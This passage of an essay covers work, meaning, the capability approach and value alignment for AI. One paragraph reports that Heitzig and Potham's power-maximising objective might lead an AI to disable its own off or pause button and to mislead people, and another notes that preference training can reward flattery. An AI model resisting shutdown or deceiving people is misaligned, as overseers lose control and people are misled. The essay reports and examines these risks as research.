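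Later researchers have better separated the loss of work from the loss of income. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, followed working-age German men from year to year and found that lost income explained only a small part of the fall in life satisfaction among those who became unemployed. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany and found that, on average, life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and recovered only partly, even after they found new work.

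Several findings suggest that much of this harm comes from being unemployed in a society where other people work. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when their partner or many people in their region were unemployed too. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement became more satisfied with their lives, even though they still had no job and their days hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects a retired person to work.

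People's daily feelings can also differ from their judgements of their lives. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010) asked more than 600 employed and unemployed Germans to reconstruct the previous day hour by hour. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed similar activities less than the employed did. But they spent more time on activities that people enjoy, and the two groups felt about equally good over the whole day. If people's judgements of their own lives matter, unemployment seems to have harmed this group more than a hedonist, who counts only feelings, might conclude.

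In *The Function and Meaning of Work and the Job*, Morse and Weiss (1955) asked 401 American men whether they would keep working if they inherited enough to live on comfortably, and 80% said yes. Lottery winners provide better evidence because they have the money and actually face that choice. In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao (2004) surveyed 117 winners who had been working when they won, and about 85% had kept working. That sample was small and included only people who replied.

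Official records avoid this problem, and they show that winners work somewhat less. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned about $1,100 less a year. American winners seem to respond more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) estimated that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced household earnings by about 50 cents. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), a survey of Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw, found that large prizes had raised life satisfaction for more than a decade but had much smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

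These studies suggest that money is good for people and that many want something from work besides money, but they don't show what a whole society without work would be like. Unemployed people lose income and standing while others keep theirs, so they are probably more miserable than people would be if nobody worked. Lottery winners probably fare better than people would in such a society, because they can keep their jobs, and those who leave can still volunteer, start a business or look after a relative who needs them. People who receive money in cash-transfer experiments also live in economies that need their labour. None of these groups has lived in a society that had time to develop other sources of status, company and purpose or, most importantly, in a world where effort made no practical difference.

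### Finding the same goods elsewhere

Many philosophers think this evidence gives little cause for alarm, because people can get everything on Jahoda's list outside paid work. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people already find excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary activities, and would find more if their jobs took less time. He also thinks work is bad for most people, partly because it puts them under a boss's control, so losing it could make their lives more meaningful. The economist Daniel Susskind suggests that people find meaning in work mainly because they spend so much of their lives there, and that they would find meaning in something else if they spent their time on that instead.

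Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that the link between work and meaning is contingent, but argues that this makes the loss worse for people alive now, because they live in societies that treat a steady job as proof that someone deserves respect. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton linked the decline of working-class jobs in the United States to a rise in deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol, and they thought the loss of marriage, community and pride had done more damage than the loss of money. Telling a man who lost such a job that he could take up painting ignores these other losses.

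Scripter's second argument is that a good source of meaning may be out of reach for a particular person, who may lack both the training for it and any interest in it. He calls this the accessibility problem. He describes meaning as "thick" when it depends on a relationship that a person has built up over time. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project, an undertaking so central to someone's life that it helps give them a reason to go on living. A long-haul driver may have spent thirty years becoming a trucker, with a trucker's skills, friends and stories. If self-driving trucks replace him, he won't learn how to become someone who cares about other worthwhile activities just by reading a list of them.

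Speed and scale make the problem worse. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack", and the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a trade, a "meaning wipe". People whose trade has disappeared can't look for the same job elsewhere, as they could if only their employer had closed. AI could bring both kinds of loss at once to people in many occupations, and a basic income would replace only their wages. Scripter adds that these losses could happen even if the economy created as many jobs as it destroyed, because the new jobs might be in another country or suit a different sort of person.

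Scripter's argument supports the claim that some people will find nothing that makes up for what they lost. He sometimes draws the stronger conclusion that nothing elsewhere can offset the loss, but he also accepts that people can form new identities, and that some do so quickly. Making up for a loss is also different from replacing what was lost. A widower may remarry and be as happy as he was before, though his second wife has not replaced his first. Similarly, the trucker might go on to have an equally good life and still have reason to grieve for the old one. The German evidence that people remain less satisfied after finding new work suggests that full recovery is far from automatic, though that study couldn't show whether lost identity was the reason.

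The argument applies only to the transition, as Scripter says. People born after the last truckers retire will have no such identity to lose. Susskind may be right about them, provided their society gives them something else to grow into. How well the generation in between fares depends partly on how fast the change comes, and Scripter is sympathetic to proposals to slow it.

### Being needed

Hobbies seem least able to replace the feeling that other people need what one does. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, whose work Scripter discusses, argue that in modern societies a job is the main way an ordinary person can contribute to the good of others. A nurse relies on a hospital's equipment, colleagues and reputation, and could do much less good alone. If she loses them, she loses a whole class of meaningful opportunities, and Kim and Scheller-Wolf expect this to harm her private life too.

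Today a nurse's work saves another nurse's time, and that nurse can look after someone else. This is true even though the hospital would replace her if she resigned, which a sceptic could take as evidence that few people are needed even now. In a post-instrumental world, an AI system could do her job better at almost no cost, so her work would free nobody. A patient may still want her there because he prefers to have a person sit with him. If so, being wanted by particular people might have to provide most of what people now get from being needed. Some people would find that an improvement, but others, especially those with few close relationships, would be left with very little.

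Shared projects offer another way to matter. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (Masny, 2025) develops the philosopher Jonathan Knutzen's argument that humanity's history can be meaningful in much the way a person's life can. On this view, extinction would be bad partly because it would leave projects such as science unfinished. Knutzen thought this reason would no longer apply if science were ever complete. Masny replies that art and the effort to treat people decently can never be finished.

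Masny's argument about extinction also bears on automation. He imagines humanity completing science in either fifty years or five thousand, with billions of people equally engaged in each case, and judges the two futures equally meaningful, other things being equal. The engagement therefore matters a great deal, and it would be missing if AI systems completed science while people waited for the results. Following Wolf, Masny holds that humanity has to take an active part in a project to gain meaning from it. He compares a species with no such projects to a person who drifts through life in a passive haze, and thinks such a species would have reason to start some.

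Collective meaning is supposed to be more than the sum of the meaning in people's lives, and Masny doesn't think everyone has to share in a project for humanity to gain meaning from it. So humanity could have a magnificent history while most people had no part in it. For a shared project to answer the worry about contribution, each person would need a role in it that the others cared about. If a town decided to build its own cathedral by hand, it would need a mason for that project even though a machine could cut better stone. But the town would have to keep preferring its own work to the machine's, and people who need a hospital are unlikely to accept a worse one so that a builder can feel useful.

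### Whether such a future is worth looking forward to

In her essay *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper imagines that AI goes well and output grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold, yet there is "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". She complains that technology so powerful ought to let us build a world we are eager to live in, but futurists describe one that people would accept with resignation. The political commentator Hanania likes Piper's work, but the essay annoyed him because he objects to the idea that a world of almost unimaginable prosperity might be disappointing.

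This disagreement depends partly on whose present life we compare with that future. A woman with a sick child, or a man whose lifelong job is ruining his back, has an enormous amount to gain if medicine improves and nobody has to work for a living. The Swedish lottery winners suggest that ordinary people also gain something lasting from being richer. A journalist or professor who loves her job and already has enough money would gain less and could lose what she values most. Such people write most of the essays about meaning after work, so it is easy to overestimate how many others feel as they do.

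But Piper's complaint would hold even if the future were better than the present. If a hundredfold increase in wealth left people healthier and more comfortable but with nothing they were eager to do, it would be an improvement and also a great waste. The evidence on unemployment gives some reason to take that possibility seriously, since more free time did not by itself lead people in Marienthal to read, organise or learn, though they were poor and had lost their jobs against their will. A rich society could give people the means and time to become good at something, but it would have to do so deliberately.

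## The capability-based account

Money and free time do people good only if they can do something with them. In his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen argued that we can't tell how well people are doing just from what they own or how satisfied they are, and proposed asking what they are able to do and be.

### Why goods and satisfaction are poor measures

Sen compares a disabled man with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. A utilitarian who wants the largest total will give the pleasure-wizard more of the money, so the disabled man ends up with less income as well as less utility from the same income. Equalising people's total satisfaction seems to help him, but Sen points out that it gives him no claim to help if he is already as contented as everyone else, whether because he is naturally cheerful, expects little from life or believes that heaven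 will reward him, even though he still can't get about. His low expectations may be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, a wish that has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get.

Measuring goods also misses the disabled man's needs. Rawls judged people's position by their share of primary goods, such as income, liberties and opportunities. The disabled man has the same share as his neighbours, so Rawls's principle gives him nothing extra for a wheelchair. Sen calls this a kind of fetishism, because it values goods without considering what they do for people. Needs also vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size, so the problem isn't limited to a few hard cases. The same objection applies to the material abundance on MacAskill's list for a viatopia. A society could be very rich and still contain many people who can't turn their share into anything they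 care about.

### From goods to capabilities

A bicycle is a good, and getting to work quickly is a functioning. As Basu and López-Calva point out in *Functionings and Capabilities* (2002), two people can own the same bicycle, but one may be unable to ride it as far because of a disability. Conversion factors are whatever helps or hinders people in turning goods into functionings. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) describe three kinds: personal, such as fitness or reading skill; social, such as gender roles and discrimination; and environmental, such as climate. A bicycle gives people much more freedom in the Netherlands, which has extensive cycle paths, than in a desert.

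Functionings alone don't show how free someone is. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving are both short of food, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Sen therefore looks at the whole capability set, which contains every combination of functionings that a person could achieve. In his notation from 1985, as Basu and López-Calva present it, the capability set of person *i* is

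Qᵢ = { bᵢ | bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)), for some fᵢ ∈ Fᵢ and some xᵢ ∈ Xᵢ }

Qᵢ contains everything the person could achieve by getting some bundle of goods and using it in some way. Suppose two teenagers, Ruth and Daniel, have free accounts with the same AI tutor.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| xᵢ | The goods a person has | An account with the tutor |
| c(xᵢ) | The characteristics of those goods, which are the same for every user | Written explanations and exercises at any hour |
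| fᵢ | One way of using those characteristics | Studying with the tutor, or having it do the homework |
| Fᵢ | All the ways of using them that are open to the person | Three for Ruth, two for Daniel |
| bᵢ | The functionings that result | (1, 1) means understanding algebra and handing in homework |
| Xᵢ | All the bundles of goods the person can get | The same single account for both |
| Qᵢ | The capability set | Larger for Ruth |

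Ruth reads well and has two free hours every evening. She can study with the tutor (1, 1), have it do her homework (0, 1), or ignore it (0, 0), so her capability set is {(1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0)}. Daniel reads slowly and looks after his brothers until bedtime, so he can't realistically study with the tutor. His capability set is {(0, 1), (0, 0)}.

If both of them let the tutor do their homework, they achieve the same functionings with the same goods. Anyone who looked only at their accounts or their homework would think they were equally well off, but Ruth could have learned algebra and Daniel couldn't. A tutor that knew more mathematics wouldn't help him, but childcare or reading lessons would, because they would add to F. A tutor that talked him through problems while he cooked might also help, because it would change c.

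Ruth's set contains Daniel's, so hers is at least as good. But if Daniel could also play for the local football club and Ruth couldn't, neither set would contain the other, and nobody could rank them without deciding what algebra and football are worth. The economist Carmen Herrero, whose model Basu and López-Calva describe, avoids this problem by assuming that everyone's capability already has a numerical score, though in practice someone has to decide what goes into that score.

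### Nussbaum's list and Sen's objection

Nussbaum thinks a theory of justice has to make some of these judgements in advance, and she has drawn up a list of ten central capabilities:

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health, including adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about safely, free from assault, and making one's own sexual and reproductive choices.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, developed through education.
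5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger.
6. Practical reason: forming an idea of a good life and planning one's own.
7. Affiliation: living with others and having their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work.

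She holds that governments should secure at least a threshold level of all ten for every citizen, because a life below it is unworthy of human dignity. A surplus of one capability can't make up for a shortage of another, so wealth would not compensate people for losing their say in politics. Ratti and Graves note that it isn't clear where the threshold lies.

In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen refuses to supply a complete list of capabilities. He accepts short lists for particular purposes, such as measuring poverty, but objects to theorists fixing a single list for every purpose, because that would pre-empt public debate about what should be on it. Nussbaum replies that some freedoms are trivial or harmful, so a theory of justice has to say which ones count. Ratti and Graves give the example of being able to become a hitman, which adds nothing to human flourishing. Nussbaum's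 list is also open to revision, and she leaves each society to work out the details.

Nussbaum is right that someone must choose which capabilities matter, and Sen has a good point that the public should make that choice. His objection is stronger against a company that trains one AI system for users in many countries. A list that its staff wrote into the system would affect people who had no part in writing it and no vote on changing it.

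### What the account asks of an AI system

On this account, an AI system should widen the range of lives that people can really lead and leave them to choose among those lives. Ratti and Graves argue that AI tools are ethically important even when nobody misuses them, because they change what people can do and what it occurs to them to try. They recommend starting with a tool's promised benefit, identifying the central capabilities involved, and then checking the conversion factors. For example, a tool that predicts the course of a patient's illness may do little for her health if her doctor has no time to discuss the prediction or she can't afford treatment.

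Technology can also change people's idea of what a particular capability involves. Ratti and Graves think social media may have changed how people understand affiliation. An auditor would then have to judge the change using an idea of friendship that the technology had already altered. Their method gives auditors good questions, but while the threshold remains vague, auditors often won't be able to use it to determine when a loss is unacceptable.

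Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, uses the capability approach to show that one ethical theory can guide different kinds of work. Ethicists can judge an AI system's purposes from outside, without knowing much about how it works. A 2019 United Nations document did this by proposing to assess AI by how well it served existing goals for development and human rights. Engineers can try to build ethical commitments into the system through its training data and measures of success. An ethicist might ask whether pupils like Daniel gain anything from the AI tutor. An engineer might train the tutor to improve what pupils can do unaided, giving it no credit for exercises they merely complete.

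### An objective that counts options

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a mathematical objective that would reward an AI system for increasing people's power to reach many possible goals. In a later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they name Sen's approach as their inspiration. They avoid the need for a list by counting every goal someone might have, and the AI does not try to work out which goals people actually have.

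A goal, in this model, is a set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. Let V(g) be the probability that she would reach goal g if she pursued it, allowing for her likely mistakes. Her power is then

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all her possible goals. Someone who can choose for certain among k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit. Setting ζ above 1 gives reliable options more weight. If ζ is 2, a choice between two coin tosses, which could lead to four outcomes with a probability of one half each, is worth log₂(4 × ¼), or zero bits.

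The AI system's reward at any moment depends on everyone's power, and it increases more when the system helps people who have little power. The reward falls as the sum of 2^(−ξW) over all people rises, where W is a person's power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the system favours the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have one bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, her term alone rises to 1. The other person's term is always above zero, so no gain in his power can bring the sum back down to 1.

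This protection weakens as more people are involved, because with the same setting, large gains for two other people could outweigh her loss. By a general result in the 2026 paper, if everyone starts with one bit, the rule protects one person's last choice against any gains to k others if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting her against gains to a million others would therefore require a ξ of about 20.

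The AI adds up these rewards over time, giving somewhat less weight to later ones, and usually picks the action with the highest expected total. Heitzig and Potham have it sometimes pick other actions because their measure probably misses some aspects of power. They tested the objective in a small grid world, where a locked door blocked a simulated human's way to a particular square. The AI didn't know which square the human wanted to reach, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows the idea can work in a very simple case, but Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested it with real people.

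They also worked out what such an AI would do in other simple situations. It would limit how many options it gives people, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. With ζ at 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that suits her goal. If β is 2, that is about six. But the AI might disable a button that would destroy it, or even one that would pause it, if people's power depended heavily on its help. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs would help them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these risks and call for independent testing.

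The objective is also weak as a version of Sen's idea because it counts goals regardless of their worth. A choice among fifty brands of cereal could count for 5.6 bits, and a choice between two careers for only one. The result depends on how finely the designers divide up the possible goals, which Heitzig and Potham recognise as a possible source of error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* defines the approach by its concern with lives that people have reason to value, which requires the judgements of worth that counting was supposed to avoid.

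### Whether it counts if an AI would do it

V(g) includes whatever help the AI would give. By this measure, an AI system that did everything its user asked would give her enormous power, even if she could do almost nothing herself. It isn't obvious that she is capable of everything it would do for her.

Whether a person gains a capability when an AI system does something for her depends on whether she values the result or doing it herself. In many cases she does gain one. A man who gets about with a wheelchair and a lift has the capability to get about, and Sen's approach would be of little use to disabled people if it excluded outside help. Similarly, if a woman just wants her tax return filed, an AI system that reliably files it gives her a real freedom. But other functionings consist partly in doing the thing oneself. An AI system could give her a finished novel but couldn't make her someone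 who had written one, which is the problem with Nozick's result machine.

Basu and López-Calva describe a model of literacy that treats people who can't read as only partly deprived if they live with someone who can. The household member can read them a letter or a medicine label, but people who can't read depend on that person being at home, willing and honest. An AI reader would remove more of the deprivation because it would be available at all hours, though people who can't read still couldn't check what it read out.

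Heitzig and Potham suggest that their AI could take dependence into account by assuming a small chance that it will one day start acting at random, or even try to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason to help people manage without it. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are the traits and abilities a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which are those abilities together with circumstances that let her use them. This distinction is useful here because AI can greatly improve the circumstances while the abilities decline.

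Brink Lindsey discusses this trade-off in an essay for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. Companies often have to decide whether to make a component or buy it. Buying may be cheaper now, but a company that makes the component may learn things that are useful later. Lindsey thinks advanced AI will force people to make similar decisions throughout their lives, and that each time they hand something over to AI, they will say they are freeing up time for what really matters. He worries that much of what really matters takes long practice to do or enjoy. He thinks people have already handed too much to markets and the state, and that their relationships, health and attention have suffered.

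Lindsey offers little evidence for that last claim, and his analogy doesn't establish what people should make themselves, since companies often have good reason to buy. But it does draw attention to how a person's choices now affect the options she has later, which Sen's formula omits because Q describes her options at only one time. A woman may freely choose to let an AI system translate for her every day for ten years and then find that she can no longer speak the language. In Bostrom's post-instrumental condition, she could get the skill back overnight, so this argument matters most before technology reaches that point.

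Yao (2026) asks which abilities would still matter if AI did its work perfectly. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* imagines an AI system that carries out any task flawlessly once someone has set the goal, but has no authority to decide which goals are right. Yao argues that people would still need five capacities:

- **End-setting:** deciding what the system is for, and changing the goal when it no longer makes sense.
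- **Reason-giving:** explaining why anyone should accept a result.
- **Contestability:** challenging a decision and getting it put right.
- **Refusal and revision:** saying no to a system and arranging things differently.
- **Participation:** taking part in shared activities where people learn to judge and to answer for their judgements.

Yao calls the learning that preserves these capacities "post-instrumental learning" and their loss "capacity dissolution". The loss is hard to notice because the work may improve at the same time. For example, a manager may approve an elegant market analysis without knowing which assumptions it relies on. People can lose some skills without losing these capacities. Hardly anyone uses logarithm tables now, and people are no less free. To evaluate a school exercise, Yao asks whether it was only a way to get a product or also taught judgement. If an essay assignment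 taught judgement, a school can allow AI and ask the student to defend the essay aloud or apply its argument to a new case.

AI systems can help by adding what Yao calls formative friction. A system might ask a user to state her goal before it starts work, or to compare alternatives before she accepts its recommendation. The effort asked of users should match the stakes and shouldn't shut out people who are disabled or short of time. Friction would make some AI products slower and more annoying, so companies that compete on convenience may be reluctant to add it.

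Yao's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much people lose by delegating. It also doesn't show that everyone needs all five capacities in every area of life, and Yao accepts that societies can divide them among citizens, professionals and institutions. But the argument helps assess abilities that people delegate to AI. Suppose an AI system wins a woman's housing appeal. If she decided what to ask for, could understand the reasons and could have refused the help, the system has extended her freedom. If she could do none of those things, she has gained a home, which is very valuable, but not much more control over her life.

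### Freedoms that people never use

A woman could have every capability on Nussbaum's list, including the freedom to make friends, and still spend forty years alone watching television. Options that she never takes up seem to add little to her flourishing.

One answer is that choosing is valuable in itself. Basu and López-Calva report an argument by Sen and the economist James Foster that being able to choose is a kind of functioning. If so, someone who stays at home when she could have gone out has achieved something different from someone with nowhere to go. This gives unused options some value, but hardly enough to make up for forty years without friends.

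Nussbaum replies that people may use the freedoms on her list or not, and "the choice is theirs". The woman may want solitude, as hermits do, and a government or company that pushed her to socialise would be replacing her idea of a good life with its own. This is a strong reason not to manage people's lives, but it doesn't show that her life is going well. Basu and López-Calva say that to assess someone's quality of life we need to know both what she could have done and what she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* notes that most people see the approach as a flexible framework and not as a precise theory of well-being. The approach is more useful to institutions and AI developers deciding what to secure for people than to people deciding how to live.

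If few people take up an option, it may not have been a real one. Loans from Marienthal's free library may have fallen because hunger and despair left people unable to read for pleasure. If so, free books had not given them the capability. That seems plausible, but if we said the same whenever people didn't use a freedom, nobody could freely choose badly, and there would be no difference between a capability and a functioning.

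Nussbaum makes an exception for children, because adults can't choose to use abilities they never developed. So a tutor could reasonably refuse to do Ruth's homework, but an adult who asks for a finished translation should usually get one.

Even with adults, leaving the choice to the person doesn't make an AI system neutral. If a woman could take any of a thousand courses and the system shows her six, it has already made most of the choice for her. To pick six that suit her, it needs some idea of what she cares about, which Heitzig and Potham's system is designed not to form. In their 2026 paper, they consider letting it gradually learn people's goals and give more weight to the more likely ones, but the goals someone is most likely to pursue may not be the ones she thinks most worthwhile.

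## The value-based account

The value-based account holds that a future is good for people to the extent that it serves the values they still hold after examining their reasons and learning the relevant facts. These values are hard to identify. Economists and AI developers mostly rely on people's preferences, which are easy to collect, but the account's defenders consider them poor evidence of what people value.

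### What a ranking leaves out

Chatbot developers collect preferences, which rank options without giving reasons, for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices, typically by the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

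If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. One person may have picked A because it was true and another because it was flattering, but both choices count the same toward the score. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that developers tend to assume that a model aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values.

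Edelman and colleagues object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice, including impulse, addiction and social pressure. A woman who puts her career ahead of her friends makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to her parents. A man who scrolls through his phone until two in the morning appears to want to scroll, even if he is looking for company. To deal with this, some economists exclude choices made under the influence of addiction, or ask what people would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair needs a judgement from outside the theory, such as what counts as addiction. The repairs can still be useful, but they only remove bad evidence, so a system that ignored the man's scrolling would still have no evidence that he wanted company.

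Without reasons, preferences are also hard to apply to new situations. A system can't predict whether a father would like to go for a swim just from his choice of salad over chips, but it can reasonably guess if its data includes his reason, that he wants to be healthy enough to play with his children. Reasons also let people argue. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits because some speech threatens people's safety, and each can answer the other. A preference model records only that the groups rank two policies differently, and it likewise treats a society's rejection of slavery as a change of taste.

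### Adaptive preferences

People's wishes also adjust to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person unconsciously stops wanting something because it is out of reach. He distinguishes this from learning, in which someone tries a thing and finds they dislike it, and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

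Sen worries about using such wishes to measure how people are doing. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had learned to expect very little, not that they were healthier. The survey asked about health, not wishes, but a woman who thinks she is well is unlikely to want a doctor.

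For Elster, it matters how a widow came not to dwell on her aches. If she consciously decided not to, her attitude would not be adaptive in his sense. For Sen this makes little difference, because a government that relied on her complaints would overlook her illness either way. An AI system that learned from her choices would make the same mistake. The value-based account has a similar problem, since she might reflect sincerely and conclude that endurance is what she values.

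### How alignment researchers define values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to find out how common it is to treat preferences as values. The team, which includes researchers at Google, found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say which group's values they meant. They classed only 3% as giving a "thick" description, one that places values in the social setting where people hold them.

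The choice of papers partly explains these figures. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers on training models with human preferences and looked at papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, so unsurprisingly most used preferences. The reviewers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 53% of the time on whether its treatment of values was thin or thick, so the 3% figure is weak evidence. The finding that few of these papers say whose values they mean is firmer, because the reviewers agreed on it about 80% of the time.

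McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field and defined value alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems put abstract values into practice in different settings and balance the demands of different groups. This definition at least allows for people changing their minds, whereas 53% of the papers in the other review treated values as fixed.

### Why not just write values down

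If preferences leave out reasons, an obvious alternative is to state values in plain language, as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec do. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text" and argue that text alone doesn't settle what a value requires. Suppose a developer has told a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could give the answers, refuse so that the student has to learn, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. Each is helpful in some sense. If the developer also tells it to be safe, it is hard to predict how the two instructions will interact in a case that neither was written for.

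Plain text can also express things that aren't values. When researchers asked the public for principles, one response was "The AI should be fun." Other people offer slogans such as "Abolish the Police", which may express a considered view about safety or just loyalty to a political side.

This argument is weaker than the one against preferences. Modern language models are good at interpreting general instructions in context, and Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) concede in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that relying on a model's own sense of what is wise could work. They worry that nobody could then check which values the model was using, or whether those values were better than average. Their alternative is also text that a language model has to interpret, but it follows a format that makes it more specific and easier to inspect.

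### What makes a model of value thick

Edelman and colleagues set three requirements for a thick model of value, their structured alternative to representing values as preferences or plain text. First, it should distinguish values from impulses, fads and addictions, and changes of mind a person would endorse from those caused by pressure. Second, it should represent things people value together, such as trust within a community. Third, it should record enough of the reasons behind a value to guide decisions in new situations.

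They describe four ways to build such a model, which designers can combine:

- Restrict what a value can be about. A designer might exclude wealth because people want it for the sake of other things. One proposal in this group defines helpful AI assistance in terms of Sen's capabilities and functionings.
- Tie values and norms to what people do. A rule would count as a norm only if a community really accepted it or adopted it by a legitimate process.
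- Check that a value serves some purpose. Honesty would pass because it is useful to many people in many situations, and a norm might pass because people could justify it to one another.
- Ask whether a value improves on an earlier one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the listener, which explains when each matters more.

The Meaning Alignment Institute is a research group that includes several of the proposal's lead authors. Its *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* compares this account to grammar, which structures what people say without deciding it for them. It gives the example of an AI assistant whose user wants to be healthy. The assistant would find out that she values vitality and the joy of movement, and would help her with those instead of trying to optimise her blood test results.

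The comparison with grammar makes the approach sound more neutral than it is. Grammar lets people express any opinion, but these tests would exclude some things that people sincerely care about. A miser may want wealth for its own sake, and a hermit's values may be useful to nobody else. Excluding these values may be right, but it is a judgement about what is worth valuing.

### Values as attentional policies

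Klingefjord and colleagues have developed the most concrete version, which describes a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice. Suppose a man is looking for a restaurant where he can catch up with an old friend. He checks which are open and which are quiet enough for a proper conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues call both criteria "attentional policies". Being open only makes the dinner possible, but intimate conversation is part of what he cares about in friendship. They define a value as a set of policies of this second sort that people tend to use together in a certain kind of situation.

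The value-based account can show that people who use the same word value different things. One person who values honesty attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how the listener might misunderstand him, and a third to whether what she says feels true to her. A system that recorded only "honesty" would treat their values as the same.

Klingefjord and colleagues use this idea in a procedure called moral graph elicitation, which works as follows:

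1. A participant picks a question that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and wanted to know what to do.
2. Another chatbot asks the participant what a good answer should take into account. If he replies with a slogan or a rule, it asks what the rule protects, when he has lived by it, or what someone he admires would pay attention to.
3. The chatbot writes a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies. He edits the card until he is satisfied, and the system merges cards that express the same value.
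4. A language model writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in each became wiser.
5. If most participants agree that the person did, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second and labels it with a context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows together make up the moral graph.

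In the abortion case, some people first said that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because of what the Bible says. When the chatbot asked what they would attend to, they mentioned whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience, and how the choice related to her faith and conscience. Others wanted to help her decide for herself without pushing their own agenda. The two groups disagree about abortion, but a chatbot could follow both cards by suggesting that she talk to an older person she trusts and leaving the decision to her.

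One value is "wiser" than another here if, in a given context, a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against other concerns. For instance, participants judged that helping users put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints.

To find the wisest values in each context, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than B, and C wiser than A. If more people voted on the first comparison, a simple count of votes might rank A first. PageRank passes part of each value's score to the values judged wiser than it, so with its usual settings B gets about 0.18, A 0.34 and C 0.47. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to asking everyone to recommend the best person they know for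 a job and then following the chain of recommendations. The method works well if people can recognise someone wiser than themselves. If they can't, a few bad judgements near the top of the graph can badly distort the ranking.

### The trial and what followed

The researchers tried the procedure in 2023, with a grant from OpenAI, on 500 Americans chosen to match the country's mix of age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose the abortion question, one about a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, or one about the weapons that rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes. Nearly all participants (97%) produced a value card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

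Most participants liked the process. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% felt well represented by it. Participants also saw where their own value ended up in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. These are good results for such divisive questions, but they concern only the procedure and the graph, because nobody in the trial used a chatbot trained on the resulting values.

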